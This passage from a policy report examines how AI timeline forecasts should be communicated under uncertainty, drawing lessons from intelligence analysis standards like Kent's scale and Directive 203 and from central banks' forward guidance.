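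The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo once thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median forecast was four years away, with a 10% chance that it would arrive within one year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25. Ord points out that almost anyone who heard "four years" would take it to mean three to five.

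Forecasts from November 2026 are still far apart. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Kokotajlo, who works with Lifland and Halstead at the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind how likely AI was to speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo said more than 50% and Erdil about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Different definitions explain part of this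 spread, but Kokotajlo and Erdil answered the same question.

The forecasts also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid 2028 for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines "haven't changed much" and that they felt "somewhat more confident".

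Twelve weeks later, they revised their forecasts substantially. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and the forecasters calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. They now all expect AI that outperforms a team of the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Before the revision, the boldest of them had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%.

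Patel (2026) described a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By mid-November, he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible, partly because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics.

These revisions are a good reason to give wide ranges. The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates a long way mainly because of one report, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

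But Ord denies that uncertainty lets a minister pick whichever plausible date is convenient. He compares such a minister to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for certainty doesn't work either, because it will probably come too late to prepare. Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast into US presidential terms, with a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A government that prepared only for the likeliest term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

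### When even a wide range claims too much

A forecaster who has no reason to prefer a median of 2040 to one of 2050 invents information by choosing either. Advocates of imprecise probabilities would report the whole range of medians instead.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, separates what people know from what they are guessing, using a six-sided die of which a player has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. The player could give three different answers about rolling a star:

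- Belief counts only the star the player has seen: 1/6.
- Plausibility counts every side that might have a star: 4/6.
- Probability assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones: 1/3.

Belief and plausibility differ because of ignorance, which a single probability doesn't show. Two experts might both put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%. One might assign 0.25 to evidence for it, 0.75 to evidence against it and nothing to ignorance. The other might assign 0.001 to evidence for it, 0.003 to evidence against it and 0.996 to ignorance. Both have three times as much evidence against extinction as for it, but the second expert has hardly any evidence. A minister might respond to the first expert by paying for protection and to the second by paying for research.

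Lohn therefore suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the danger. However, the second expert's belief of 0.001 and plausibility of 0.997 are compatible with almost any outcome. An imprecise forecast is more useful if the forecaster says what evidence would narrow it.

### Extinction forecasts and the limits of track records

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject probabilities of human extinction as a basis for AI policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, July 2024), they point out that insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts. There are no comparable precedents for extinction from AI and no reliable theory of it, so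 Narayanan and Kapoor regard the estimates as guesses. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the estimates from AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of those from expert forecasters were close to zero.

They argue that track records can't show whom to trust either. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. That assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, about 80,000 would be enough, but no forecaster will ever have a record that long on AI disasters.

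They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts AI models disadvantages people who would benefit from them, and owes those people a reason that doesn't depend on someone's guess.

One reader, Aryeh Englander, replied in the comments on the newsletter, formerly called AI Snake Oil, that the uncertainty also applies to the case against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, they can't be confident of this either, and a government that does nothing is also acting on a guess.

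Narayanan and Kapoor are much less critical of capability forecasts. They accept that forecasters can build a track record on AI milestones, although they worry about how those milestones are defined. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

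### Dates that speed up a race

Publishing a precise forecast may lead competitors to rush. A company might need 24 months to build a system and want another 12 to test it. If a rival publishes a credible forecast that it will finish in 30 months, the company can stay ahead only by cutting its tests to less than six months. But the effect depends on what the company would otherwise have believed. If it had feared that the rival would finish in 26 months, the forecast gives it four more months for testing. A vague forecast such as "soon" may therefore do more to start a race than a precise date.

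Governments race too, and one that expects transformative AI soon may choose measures that help for a few years and backfire later. Ord says that White House officials drafting limits on chip exports to China considered that the limits might push China to build its own chip industry, but concentrated on shorter timelines. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to get good at making chips. This risk is a reason to publish a range rather than to publish nothing.

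Other people may also treat a date as a target or a reference point. OpenAI has already made March 2028 a goal for its automated researcher, and engineers with a deadline will try to meet it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect published medians to influence later forecasters, who may adjust them slightly instead of starting afresh. Forecasts could then converge without new evidence. Forecasters can reduce this problem by writing down their own estimates before looking at anyone else's.

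A short timeline can also be an argument for slowing down. Lifland and colleagues used theirs to call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Kokotajlo and Erdil, despite their different forecasts, agreed in Patel's discussion that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty. But Lifland and colleagues also warn that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, which some readers may take as a reason to hurry.

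### Details that help attackers

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and that they had promptly told the US government. They did not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines".

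If attackers knew when a model had found the weaknesses, and how advanced that model was, they could forecast when a model that anyone can download would be able to do the same. Without the discovery dates, banks and hospitals can't make that forecast either.

The companies gave defenders a different date, their target for moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers. They had expected the move to take several more years but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. A bank can copy that schedule without knowing how the attack works.

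A day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She supports holding back a discovery that threatens existing systems while people assess it and fix the systems, but she opposes slowing legitimate research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the two AI companies cite her argument with approval.

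If she is right that others will make the same discoveries, secrecy only works temporarily. So a company that withholds a forecast for security reasons could also say when it will review that decision. The joint statement sets no date for a review.

### Plans that work whatever the date

The move to post-quantum cryptography is worth making whether the first serious attack comes from a quantum computer or from an AI model, but the people who carry it out still need dates. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which sets rules for protecting US national security systems, urged their operators on 2 December to speed up the change ahead of a 1 January deadline. The AI companies also had plans to switch before they found the weaknesses, so the discoveries changed only how fast they moved.

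Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Whether a policy suits the whole range depends on its cost. Take a danger that would do $200 million of damage and has a chance of somewhere between 10% and 40%:

- A safeguard that costs $10 million and prevents all the damage is worth buying if the chance is above 5%. The whole range is above that, so nobody needs a narrower forecast.
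- A safeguard that costs $50 million is worth buying only above 25%. Part of the range is below that, so a narrower forecast could change the decision.

A government that adopts only policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible will reject some expensive ones that it would need if the risk were high. Holly Elmore's demand for a pause doesn't depend on small changes in timelines, but a pause is expensive, so people who estimate a lower risk than she does may still want better evidence.

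Ord applies similar reasoning to writing books. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and that there is a 20% chance transformative AI will arrive before then. The book therefore keeps about 80% of its expected value, and raising the chance to 25% would rarely change an author's mind. If the chance were 60%, the book would keep only 40% of its value, and a quicker project might be better.

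### How to tell justified imprecision from strategic vagueness

A wide forecast can still turn out badly. Ord's range gives transformative AI only a 10% chance of arriving within three years, so an arrival in 2028 would count against it. Kokotajlo and Erdil will also learn something by the end of 2028. If Kokotajlo's "more than 50%" means 60%, their Brier scores on the question Patel asked will be:

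| Outcome | Kokotajlo (60%) | Erdil (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses every human expert before 2029 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| It does not | 0.36 | 0.04 |

Forecasters can also grade a detailed scenario, which they couldn't do with a statement like "AI may transform society." In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

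Four questions help to show why a forecast is imprecise:

1. Does the speaker give a range? Someone who is honestly uncertain can usually still rule something out.
2. Has the speaker said what evidence would change the forecast?
3. Is the speaker precise where precision pays? A company that gives investors dates but regulators only adjectives probably has some reason other than uncertainty.
4. Does a confidential version exist, and who has it? If the officials who must act have seen it, security is a believable reason for keeping it from the public. If only the company has seen it, self-interest becomes more likely. If there isn't one, the company may be unable to make the forecast or may have chosen not to try.

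Most of the imprecision in the joint statement on cryptography looks justified. Anthropic and OpenAI give no range for when attackers might find the weaknesses, and they don't say what would make the threat immediate. But they are precise about replacing their own systems early, which costs them money, and vague about discoveries that would have advertised their models' abilities. The government also has a confidential version. Leaving out the discovery dates does suit the companies, though, because outsiders can't check that they reported the weaknesses "promptly".

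A worse example is an August 2026 letter from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, which predicted a growing number of increasingly complicated AI cyberattacks in the months ahead (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The prediction gives no numbers or end date, so almost any rise in attacks would fit it, and it is hard to think of evidence that would count against it. OpenAI is more precise elsewhere, for example about its research goal for March 2028. By the time of the letter, it also had its early evidence about Astra's cyberattack capability, so at least one signatory knew something more specific about what was coming.

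This doesn't prove that the vagueness was strategic. Several companies had to agree on the wording, and the number of attacks depends on criminals as well as on AI. But the signatories could have given a range for when models that anyone can download would be able to carry out such attacks, which depends much less on what criminals decide.

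## Numbers and words in intelligence analysis

Vague wording makes it easier for a group to sign the same document, because the members don't have to agree on what it means. American intelligence officers found this out in 1951, after they wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union and its allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 article for the CIA's in-house journal, recounts how a senior State Department planner asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the estimate, answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

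Friedman and colleagues describe a more serious misunderstanding. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion.

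### Kent's scale and the "poets"

Kent and his colleague Max Foster, a lawyer, tried to give each phrase a number. They began with eleven phrases but decided the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Their final scale had five: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%), each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned additions such as "serious" or "distinct". By that rule, OpenAI's statement in August 2026 that Astra "may meet" its Critical threshold would have meant the company could not estimate the odds.

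Some colleagues resisted, and Kent called them the "poets". They thought he was giving language a "bogus precision", and they wanted phrases like "may well" for cases where the evidence would not support "probably". They also pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss a carefully chosen term. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. He gave up trying to print the scale in every estimate, and the CIA later wrote in an introduction to his essay that his efforts to quantify judgments "did not prevail".

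Kent also suspected that analysts, himself included, looked for expressions that seemed definite but freed them from responsibility for the estimate. This is strategic vagueness, though Kent thought it was often unconscious.

Readers also distorted the phrases. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed how officials understood 41 of them. Officials largely agreed about "probable" but disagreed about many others, and policy offices consistently took the phrases to mean lower odds than intelligence analysts did. An analyst who softened a warning could therefore expect policy readers to discount it further.

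### What the American standard requires

American agencies did eventually adopt a scale. The National Intelligence University traces the present rules to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2002 estimate that wrongly concluded Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2004, Congress required the agencies to check whether their reports properly expressed uncertainty. The current rules are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of these terms or an approved synonym:

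| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Some of the ranges are wide, so a minister who hears that damage is "unlikely" can't tell whether the chance of it is above 25%, the point at which the $50 million safeguard in the earlier example becomes worth buying.

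Directive 203 also separates likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is. Most people, for example, would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Because readers confuse the two, the directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

Other provisions would improve most public statements about AI. Analysts should address when an event may happen as well as how likely it is, name indicators that would change their judgment, and explain how that judgment differs from their earlier ones. They should not avoid difficult judgments "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". An analyst who follows these rules has to explain changing a forecast from 2029 to 2028, so revision becomes a normal part of the work.

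It is less clear how far analysts follow the rules. One former practitioner wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he had written and edited used the framework. The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main publications in 1976, but by 2015 its guidance said the agency "does not condone" them. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are, so they can't tell whether the events they call "likely" happen 55% to 80% of the time.

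### How much accuracy the words lose

Friedman and colleagues studied 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the range that a verbal expression covers, then measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 93% chance to events that happen 93% of the time. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.065. Rounding the forecast to 87.5%, the middle of "very likely", raises the score to 0.068. If the forecaster writes only "we assess that it will happen", readers learn little more than that the chance is above 50%. Using the middle of that range, 75%, raises the score to 0.098, about 50% worse than the original.

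Across the whole set, the average losses were:

| Wording | Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 terms | 7 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 3 | 11.8% | 236% |
| "We assess" and similar verbs | 2 | 31.4% | 562% |

The superforecasters, who were the top 2% of performers each year, had median losses of 1.7%, 55% and 142%. The larger percentages are partly due to their scores already being close to zero, so that even a small absolute loss was large in relative terms.

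These results make a strong case against "we assess" but only a weak one against a well-defined scale of seven terms. A minister reading an average forecaster's estimate would lose almost nothing by seeing "very likely" instead of 87%, provided both knew the scale. The loss matters more with the best forecasters, who could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability. Practice, teamwork and an hour of training predicted who could make such fine distinctions, but education and skill with numbers did not.

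Professional analysts can also forecast well. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities in internal drafts, and two outside experts later judged what had happened. In 94% of cases, the analysts had given a probability above 50% to an event that happened or 50% or below to one that did not. The average Brier score was 0.074.

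The analysts were too cautious, though. Events they called 75% likely happened more than 75% of the time, and events they called 25% likely happened less than 25% of the time. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes attribute this to a norm of caution among people who must defend their judgments to sceptical managers and clients. If they are right, ministers get the most hedged forecasts on the questions they care about most.

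The sample leaves out some of the vaguest forecasts. About 16% had no number because the analysts had used words like "could" or "might", and about a fifth of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome. When Mandel and Barnes counted the "could" and "might" forecasts as 50%, the Brier score worsened only to 0.097. Mandel and Barnes also contrast the Canadian results with Tetlock's earlier finding that political experts were overconfident and much less accurate. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, worry that the two sets of results are not comparable. But a later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same combination of good calibration and underconfidence in 2,013 further forecasts that used words rather than numbers.

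The secretariat left the Canadian numbers out of its finished reports, so they never reached ministers. The analysts could evidently produce useful probabilities, but the study can't show how ministers would have reacted to them.

### How officials react to numbers

Critics fear that numerical forecasts look more scientific than they are and will tempt leaders into rash action. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them senior military officers. The officials read about operations such as a hostage rescue raid. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, and others read that the chance was 65%. They then rated their support for the operation from 1 to 7.

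Among 199 officials at one military college, those who saw numbers supported action less than those who saw words (an average of 4.52 against 5.33) and were more willing to wait for further information (4.11 against 3.14). Numbers made no significant difference to overall support among 208 officials at another college, but lowered it among 1,458 members of the public. Numbers made none of the groups more willing to act overall, so the critics' fear looks misplaced, at least for imaginary missions in a survey.

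In the experiment, caution meant not sending soldiers on a dangerous raid. With AI, the same caution could delay precautions, because a minister who reads that there is a 30% chance of a dangerous capability within two years might wait for better evidence before acting. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser could not tell whether the officials had thought harder about the risks or simply disliked acting on numbers.

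In their second experiment, they asked the 208 officials to estimate probabilities for 35 questions about world affairs, either as percentages or with one of seven phrases. Those who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse on average, because they chose extreme figures too often. The weakest performers accounted for most of the difference, and among the better half of the officials it was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the tournament results, because many of the tournament forecasters had training and all had made at least 25 forecasts in a year. Officials who have never practised may do better with defined words.

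### Whether leaders wanted the precision

Leaders sometimes demand more precision than analysts can honestly supply. Kent describes officials in the 1960s who insisted on knowing the number, type and performance of the missiles China would have in mid-1970. If the analysts called this impossible to estimate, the officials asked what the analysts were paid for, or threatened to go to somebody who knew less. The analysts gave in but called their figures "assumptions for planning" instead of estimates. They once overprinted such tables in red, in case someone separated the tables from the warnings.

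In 2007, two branches of the US government had different reasons to want an estimate on Iran. Congress had required one by law, along with an unclassified summary (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). The Congressional Research Service (2008) observed that Congress was becoming more interested in such estimates despite, or perhaps because of, its experience with the one on Iraq.

In ODNI's *Iran* (2007), US intelligence agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. In a footnote, they defined the programme narrowly as weapon design and secret work on uranium, excluding the declared enrichment plants that Iran was still expanding. They also forecast, with moderate confidence, that Iran would probably be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015.

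The finding about 2003 got far more attention than the forecast. Goodman and Bowen (2008), in *Behind Iran’s nuclear weapons “halt”*, wrote that the finding had removed any grounds for military action for the foreseeable future. President George W. Bush complained in his memoirs that the estimate had tied his hands on the military side. He objected to the conclusion rather than to its precision, but a vaguer conclusion would have left him more room to act. A legislature that wants to restrain a government may therefore ask for precise forecasts that the government would rather not make public. Agencies know that presidents may resent such findings, and the dismissals of 2025 probably added to their concern.

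In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him widely differing estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that the leader of the CIA team put the chance as high as 95%, and the agency's deputy director of intelligence put it at 60%. Most of the others said about 80%, but some went as low as 30% or 40%. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

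Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that somebody should have combined the estimates. They imagine two urns that look the same, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60% chance of drawing red. A president who hears 40% from one adviser and 80% from another, and has no reason to trust either more, should also act as if the chance were 60%. In an interview with WUSF (2014), Friedman added that by settling on 50/50, Obama had given the most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates. Even with equal weight, the estimates of 30%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% would have averaged 61%.

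An average doesn't remove errors the advisers all share, and the Iraq estimate had given Obama reason to suspect such errors. He ordered the raid anyway, so a figure of 61% would probably not have changed his decision. Bin Laden was there, but this doesn't prove that 95% was a better estimate than 60%.

The spread among advisers matters more when a leader has to choose between acting and waiting. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend giving leaders one probability and a statement of how far new information might move it. Lohn's objection that a single probability of extinction hides ignorance is largely about the lack of such a statement. If next month's tests could push a 25% forecast to 60%, a leader has a reason to wait for them, provided waiting does little harm, but that reason disappears if no foreseeable evidence will change the forecast.

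### Markets and tournaments inside government

A market can combine many people's estimates without a meeting. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and a price of 40 cents suggests a probability of about 40%. In 2003, the Pentagon's research agency planned to open a Policy Analysis Market, where people could trade forecasts about politics and economics in the Middle East. Two senators attacked it as a way to bet on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before anyone could test how accurate its prices would be.

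In 2010, US intelligence agencies opened a classified prediction market to staff with security clearances. Researchers later compared its forecasts with those in ordinary intelligence reports. The reports contained no probabilities, so five analysts who had not written them estimated the probabilities they implied. The market's forecasts were more accurate than these estimates. But the analysts' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, and marginally more accurate once they had read the reports. Their estimates of what a report implied also closely matched their own forecasts. The market may therefore have beaten the reports only because it was unclear exactly what the reports predicted.

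The market closed in 2020 despite a respectable record. Britain started a similar platform that year called Cosmic Bazaar, a tournament in which officials enter probabilities and earn scores for accuracy. About 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts on it in its first year. A platform like this gives officials practice and the government a record of who forecasts well, but ministers can ignore it as easily as they can ignore a report.

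### Blame for misses, then for false alarms

Critics accused the American agencies of failing to connect the dots after the attacks of September 2001, and of connecting dots that did not belong together after the invasion of Iraq. Mandel and Barnes call this "accountability ping-pong", a term they take from Tetlock and Mellers. An agency recently blamed for one kind of error becomes more tolerant of the other kind, until it is blamed for that too.

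Take an agency that tracks 100 possible threats and is perfectly calibrated. It gives 60 of them a 5% chance (3 prove real), 20 of them a 30% chance (6 prove real) and 20 of them an 80% chance (16 prove real). It can choose how readily to issue a warning:

| Agency warns if the chance is above | False alarms | Missed threats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 9 |
| 20% | 18 | 3 |

After a disaster, the agency lowers the probability at which it issues a warning from 50% to 20%, and after enough false alarms it raises it back to 50%. Its analysts know no more than they did before. Only better forecasts could reduce both missed disasters and false alarms at once.

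If the agency reported its probabilities instead of "warning" or "no warning", ministers could choose the cut-off themselves and set it lower for worse dangers. They would also have to share the blame for the result, which may be why some prefer a plain warning. A long record of scored forecasts would protect the agency if the forecasts were well calibrated. Tetlock and Mellers also favor judging analysts partly by their methods.

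Critics accused OpenAI in 2019 of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2, and California accused it in 2026 of ignoring a foreseeable danger. Without a scored record of its forecasts, OpenAI can't show that its judgment was sound in either case.

### Which lessons apply to AI

Governments could apply Directive 203's vocabulary to AI immediately, because it needs no track record. They could also combine conflicting forecasts. For example, Kokotajlo gives a probability of more than 50%, and Erdil about 20%, for the same event before 2029. A minister with no reason to prefer either forecast should plan for a probability near 40% rather than choose the figure that suits the budget. The minister should also expect this estimate to change, as the AI Futures Project's forecasts did in November 2026.

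The accuracy results are harder to apply to AI timelines. The tournament forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, and the Canadian forecasts mostly covered a year or less. Friedman and colleagues say they cannot use their data to assess forecasts that look several years ahead. Election forecasters get feedback every few months, but someone who forecasts in 2026 that AI will reach a certain level by 2032 may wait six years for it. There is no good evidence that the difference between 30% and 35% is meaningful in such a forecast.

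Intelligence analysts also don't build what they forecast. Mandel and Barnes contrast them with doctors, who may be overconfident but are unlikely to question their forecasts if their patients recover. An AI company, like a doctor, can influence the outcome it forecasts. It can speed up a project to meet its date, delay a release or change the definition of a threshold, so a correct forecast may reflect that control rather than good judgment. A government analyst who estimates when a Chinese laboratory will match an American model is in much the same position as one who estimates when Iran will have enough uranium.

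But companies know more about their next model than any outsider, and many questions about it are answered within months. OpenAI's staff, for example, could have written down a probability when they got their early evidence about Astra and scored it less than four weeks later. A company that did this for every new model and every threshold would have dozens of scored forecasts within a few years. These would show whether its forecasters were well calibrated a few months ahead, but not whether their forecasts about 2032 were reliable.

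## What central banks learned from publishing forecasts

A central bank, like an AI company, has some control over what it forecasts. It sets a short-term interest rate to steer inflation, and many central banks publish forecasts of both.

### Why the forecast is part of the policy

Central banks set a very short-term rate, but families and companies mostly borrow for years. As Rugaber (2026) explains in *New Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s decision to drop forward guidance*, investors' expectations heavily influence longer-term rates, so officials can change those rates by signalling what they will do next. If investors expect the central bank's rate to stay at 4%, a two-year loan will cost about 4% a year. If the central bank persuades them that its rate will be 2% next year, the loan will cost about 3% a year, the average of the two rates, even before the central bank makes the cut.

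In 2005, Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, used Diego Maradona's second goal against England in the 1986 World Cup to illustrate how expectations affect monetary policy. Maradona ran almost straight past five players because each expected him to swerve. Similarly, a central bank can sometimes leave its own rate unchanged because investors, who expect it to act, have already moved longer-term interest rates.

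Forward guidance is a central bank's public statement about its likely future interest rates. It can be a forecast or a promise, and the difference matters most in a slump, when the rate is already near zero. If the bank says it expects to keep the rate there for two years, people may conclude that it expects two bad years, and spend less. If it promises to keep the rate there even after the economy recovers, they have a reason to borrow and spend now, but only if they believe the bank will keep its promise when it would prefer to raise rates. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) calls the forecast "Delphic", after the Greek oracle, and the promise "Odyssean", after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast.

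### Rate paths, fan charts and dots

New Zealand's central bank began publishing a forecast of its own interest rates in 1997. Norway's followed in 2005 and Sweden's Riksbank in 2007. All three say that their forecasts will change with the economy. Norway's central bank also publishes a breakdown of each revision, showing how much came from, say, the exchange rate or weaker demand. Readers can see whether the bank has changed its view of the economy or of how to respond to it.

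Investors don't have to believe the interest-rate path a central bank publishes. In September 2011, the Riksbank's rate was 2% and its published path showed the rate rising, but investors expected cuts. Lars Svensson, an economist and then a deputy governor of the Riksbank, had repeatedly voted for a lower path. The Riksbank began cutting that December, as investors had expected, and its rate went below zero in February 2015.

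In 1996, the Bank of England began to publish its inflation forecast as a fan chart to show its uncertainty. The chart's shaded bands widen further into the future, and together they are meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time. The Bank calculated what inflation would be if interest rates followed the path investors expected, rather than forecasting its own rate. If the result was well below the 2% target, readers could infer that the Bank thought the rates investors expected were too high.

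The Federal Reserve has published its "dot plot" four times a year since 2012. Each of its 19 policymakers anonymously marks the interest rate they think would be appropriate at the end of each of the next few years. The chart is a collection of personal opinions, but CaixaBank Research's *Warsh's Fed* notes that investors tend to read the median dot as the Fed's intention, even when it hides deep disagreement. The median has often been wrong. In December 2015, for example, it implied four quarter-point rises in 2016, but the Fed made one.

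### Two unemployment thresholds

In August 2011, after the financial crisis, the Fed said it expected to keep its interest rate near zero at least until mid-2013. It later extended this date to late 2014 and then to mid-2015. Investors could read each extension as a promise to keep rates low for longer or as a sign that the Fed's economic forecast had worsened. On 12 December 2012, the Fed replaced the date with a condition. It would keep its rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, provided that it forecast inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead and that longer-term inflation expectations stayed stable. If the economy recovered early, investors could now expect an earlier rate rise without waiting for the Fed to announce a new date.

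The Bank of England did something similar on 7 August 2013, under its new governor, Mark Carney. It said it would not raise its rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. The commitment would end early under any of three conditions, which the Bank called "knockouts": its forecast for inflation 18 to 24 months ahead rose to 2.5% or more, the public's expectations of inflation became unstable, or low rates endangered the financial system in a way regulators could not contain.

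| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 6.5% | 7% |
| Unemployment when announced | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| When the bank expected to reach it | About mid-2015 | Mid-2016 or later |
| First figure below it | 6.3% in April 2014 | 6.9% in the three months to February 2014 |
| First rise in interest rates | December 2015 | November 2017 |

The Fed's forecast was off by about a year and the Bank of England's by more than two. American unemployment fell partly because people left the labour force, and the official rate counts only those who are looking for work. In Britain, output per worker barely grew, so producing the same amount took more workers than the Bank had expected.

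Both banks dropped their thresholds shortly before the official figures fell below them. In December 2013, the Fed said it would probably keep its rate near zero "well past" the point where unemployment fell below 6.5%, and in March 2014 it removed the 6.5% figure. Carney replaced the British threshold in February 2014 with a broader judgment about how much spare capacity the economy had. The Bank of England next changed its rate in August 2016, when it made a cut.

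Neither bank broke its word, because both had said that crossing the threshold would not automatically lead to a rise in interest rates. In this report's terms, it was a threshold without a trigger. But many people had understood "7%" as the point at which borrowing would become more expensive. In June 2014, after further mixed signals, a member of Parliament compared the Bank of England to an "unreliable boyfriend".

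These thresholds had nearly ideal resolution criteria. National statistics offices published the unemployment rate every month, and nobody could accuse Carney of redefining it. But the rate proved an unreliable guide to what the banks cared about, which was whether the economy could grow without pushing up inflation. An AI capability threshold can fail in the same way if a model passes the specified test years early but still can't do the dangerous task outside it. A developer would then have to choose between adopting costly safeguards that may be unnecessary and changing the rule in a way that looks like an excuse.

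### Can a public forecast make people less well informed?

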